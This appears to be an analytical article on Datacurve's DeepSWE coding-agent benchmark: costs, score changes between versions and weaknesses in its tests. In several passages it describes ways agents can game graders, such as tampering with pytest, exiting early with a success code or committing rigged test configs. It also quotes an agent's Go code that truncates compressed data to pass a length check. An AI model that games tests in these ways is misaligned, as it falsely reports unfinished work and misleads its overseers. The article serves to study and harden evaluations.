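A leaderboard that ignored the discount would therefore make DeepSeek V4 Pro look almost five times as expensive as it is. If this was a typical attempt, the discount would cut the model's cost per pass from about $55 to $11, roughly what GPT-5.5 cost per pass in June. That would make it a reasonable purchase instead of a terrible one for someone with a good way to spot failed attempts.

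Provider routing can affect the cost and the score. Because the model is free to download, many companies host it, and a routing service may send consecutive requests to different companies. The second company has not cached the earlier request, so it charges full price. Some companies may also compress the model or limit how much text it can handle, and either can make it perform worse.

The effort setting could matter even more. GPT-5.5's score rose by 22 points between medium and xhigh reasoning effort, and Datacurve's launch table didn't list a setting for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro might not gain as much from higher effort, but without knowing the setting, readers can't tell whether 8% was close to its best score.

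Datacurve doesn't appear to have answered the complaint publicly. Its June rerun didn't test the complaint, because DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't among the eight models on the first version 1.1 leaderboard. Together AI's results don't settle the complaint, but they show how quickly the 8% score went out of date. The August version of the model solved 100 of the 113 tasks at least once. The launch version passed about 36 of its 452 attempts, so it solved at most about 36 tasks. Most of the improvement presumably came from the new model, though better settings may have contributed.

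### What version 1.1 changed

In version 1.0, the verifier ran in the same container where the agent had worked, so an agent could have tampered with the software that would grade it. In a Python project, for example, an agent could have edited the installed copy of pytest, a program that runs tests, to make it always report success.

In version 1.1, released in June, the agent has to commit its changes. According to Datacurve's readme, the grading software then extracts those commits as a patch and applies it in a fresh container. Changes outside the repository, such as an altered pytest, don't carry over to the new container, and neither do leftover processes of the kind that might have caused the Chromium failures. However, an agent that builds the whole feature but forgets to commit it now fails, because it has submitted nothing.

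Another shortcut is to stop the tests before they can fail. When a program ends, it returns a number to the operating system, and zero means success. Suppose an agent added a line to the recipe website's code that ends the program with a zero as soon as a test loads it. A verifier that checked only that number would pass the attempt, although no test had run. Version 1.1 writes a report listing the name and result of every test that defines the task. If an agent has deleted or skipped a test, the report lists it as missing and the attempt fails.

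These reports also make honest mistakes easier to find because they include the error message for each failed test. An outsider can check whether every model fails the same test, or whether a whole group of attempts failed on the same browser connection. In version 1.0, a reader found the Quill problem only by taking the time to go through the logs.

Datacurve also deleted the later git history, so an agent can't use `git log` to find a similar feature added after the task's starting commit. Shi's talk describes a larger deletion that leaves only the starting commit. If that is right, agents also lose the older commits, which can show why the code works as it does. The remaining fixes, to unstable tests and drifting dependencies, only reduce the number of correct solutions that fail by chance. An unstable test that wrongly fails a correct solution one time in ten lowers a model's overall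 score by less than 0.1 points.

The separate container doesn't stop every kind of tampering. An agent can commit a rigged test configuration file along with its solution, and the patch will carry the file into the fresh container. The test report might not reveal this, because the rigged configuration could mark every test as present and passed. Datacurve says its isolated grading follows SWE-bench's approach, but Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving a single task, which worked because the agent or its patch could modify the container. Datacurve claims only that "some easier shortcuts no longer work".

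### Had any of the projects already built these features?

Deleting the later history protects only new runs. For the attempts it had already published, Datacurve relies on its search of the original repositories, which found no similar features as of 5 June.

This is fairly strong evidence about copying from git history. The version 1.0 containers existed before the release in late May, so any merged feature in their history should also be in the project's code as of 5 June. But the search might have missed partial merges, such as half of a feature or a helper function that solves the hardest part.

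The search also covered only the projects themselves. Another library may offer the same feature, and a model could have learned it from there during training. For instance, a model asked to add rolling windows to Narwhals, a Python library for tables of data, was almost certainly trained on code that uses rolling windows in pandas, a much more popular library. This isn't cheating, since programmers often borrow designs from other libraries, but it means that a task can be new to a project without requiring the model to come up with a new idea.

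The result also doesn't cover anything after 5 June. A maintainer could still merge one of the published reference solutions, and later models might then train on it as part of the project's ordinary code. The search doesn't rule out tampering with the tests either, and Datacurve claims only that the version 1.0 results are free of "this form of cheating".

### How far did the scores move?

Datacurve ran ten configurations on both versions, which gives a rough idea of how much the repaired faults had affected scores. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

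| Model and effort | v1.0 | v1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 70% | 67% | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62% | 64% | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 48% | 54% | +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 58% | 59% | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 58% | 54% | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 51% | 52% | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 47% | 49% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 56% | 52% | −3.8 |
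| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 28% | 37% | +9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 32% | 30% | −1.8 |

Apart from Gemini 3.5 Flash, the score changes nearly cancel out, averaging −0.04 points. Scores should have fallen if many passes in version 1.0 had depended on tampering with the tests, and risen if broken tasks had caused a lot of good work to fail. The two effects could have offset each other, but more likely both were small.

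The pattern within each model also looks more like chance than the effect of a repair. GPT-5.5 lost three points at xhigh and gained six at medium, although it attempted the same tasks in the same containers at both settings. Repairing a task should usually raise a model's score at every setting, or at least not lower it at any of them.

Chance alone can produce changes of this size. For two scores near 50%, each based on 452 independent attempts, the margin of error for the difference is

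1.96 × √(2 × 0.50 × 0.50 / 452) = 0.065, or 6.5 points.

Luck between runs should account for no more than this. A model that always passes some tasks and always fails others would vary much less, and the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty because both versions use the same 113. GPT-5.5's six-point gain at medium is within the margin, though part of it may be real.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's 9.1-point gain is harder to dismiss as chance. Its margin is about 6.1 points, and with ten configurations, a jump of at least 9.1 points would occur by chance in only about one rerun in 30. Kim's four tasks can't explain the gain either, because they could have added at most 3.5 points, while 9.1 points corresponds to about ten tasks.

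Datacurve's announcement reports Gemini 3.5 Flash's jump without explaining it. One possible explanation is the 90-minute time limit. Gemini wrote six times as many tokens per attempt as GPT-5.5, so a slow connection to its provider could delay it more. An agent that runs out of time fails, even if the model didn't cause the delay. Datacurve stopped publishing running times in version 1.1 because they depended so much on the provider's load and the host machine, and the same conditions can affect whether a long attempt finishes. Google might also have updated the model between the two runs, or the new git setup might have suited it better.

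Whatever the cause, it changed the order of two models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was four points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and seven points ahead in June. A reader comparing cheaper models in May would have picked the wrong one because of a gap that looked meaningful. The top models that Datacurve ran in both versions kept their order.

### Tests that accept incomplete work

DeepSWE's tests pass many attempts that break a requirement of the task, a fault that probably affects far more attempts than all the others together. Yao and colleagues examined 2,848 passing attempts from version 1.0 and found that 1,240 (43.5%) broke a requirement. Without those passes, the pass rate across all the attempts they considered would fall from 45.7% to 25.8%. If GPT-5.5 lost the average share of its passes, its launch score would be about 40%. Version 1.1 did little about this fault because it kept the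 same tasks, apart from some unstable tests that Datacurve removed.

One of their examples is a clear case of reward hacking, on a task from wazero, a program that runs WebAssembly code. The task involved compressed snapshots, and a test checked that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another. The agent's code did this:

```go
if len(compData) >= len(baseComp) && len(baseComp) > 0 {
    compData = compData[:len(baseComp)-1]
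}
```

If the compressed data is too long, the code cuts off the end to make it one byte shorter than the data the test compares it with. The result is no longer a valid compressed file, so nobody could restore a snapshot from it. The attempt still passed because the test compared only the lengths. A separate container wouldn't have helped, because the committed code itself makes the cut. To catch this, the test would have to decompress the data and check the result.

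Another example looks like an honest oversight. The agent had to let users of the programming language ABS assign values to part of a list in steps, including backwards. With `a = [1, 2, 3]`, the command `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the list and give `[3, 2, 1]`. The agent's code overwrote the list while still reading from it, which gives `[1, 2, 1]`. The official tests only assigned values from a separate list, where this can't happen.

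Whether a case like that should fail an otherwise good solution is debatable, and the count depends heavily on the answer. Yao and colleagues refuted a pass for missing an unstated requirement only if at least half of the models had met that requirement without being told. They also tried a method that needed less work, running the tests written for a few attempts on every other attempt at the same task. It rejected 1,822 of the 2,848 passes, but the full audit agreed with only about half of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to prompts that left a requirement unclear. The 43.5% is therefore an estimate based on one reasonable standard, and a more lenient standard would lower it.

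Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness without judging any agent's work. They took each reference solution, removed one block of changed lines at a time, and ran the verifier on the rest. On 36 of the 106 tasks they could use, at least one incomplete version still got full marks. A task counts towards the 36 if the tests don't detect the removal of just one block, and a reference solution with 668 lines has many, so the result doesn't mean that a third of DeepSWE's passes are wrong. Some blocks may also contain only documentation, and tests of behaviour wouldn't detect its removal.

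They still call DeepSWE's verifiers "the strongest official verifiers we examined" in an audit that also covered five other benchmarks. Hand-written tests for large new features seem to leave gaps even when the writers are careful. DeepSWE's all-or-nothing grading makes it look stricter than it is, because an agent has to pass every test but can ignore any requirement the tests don't cover.
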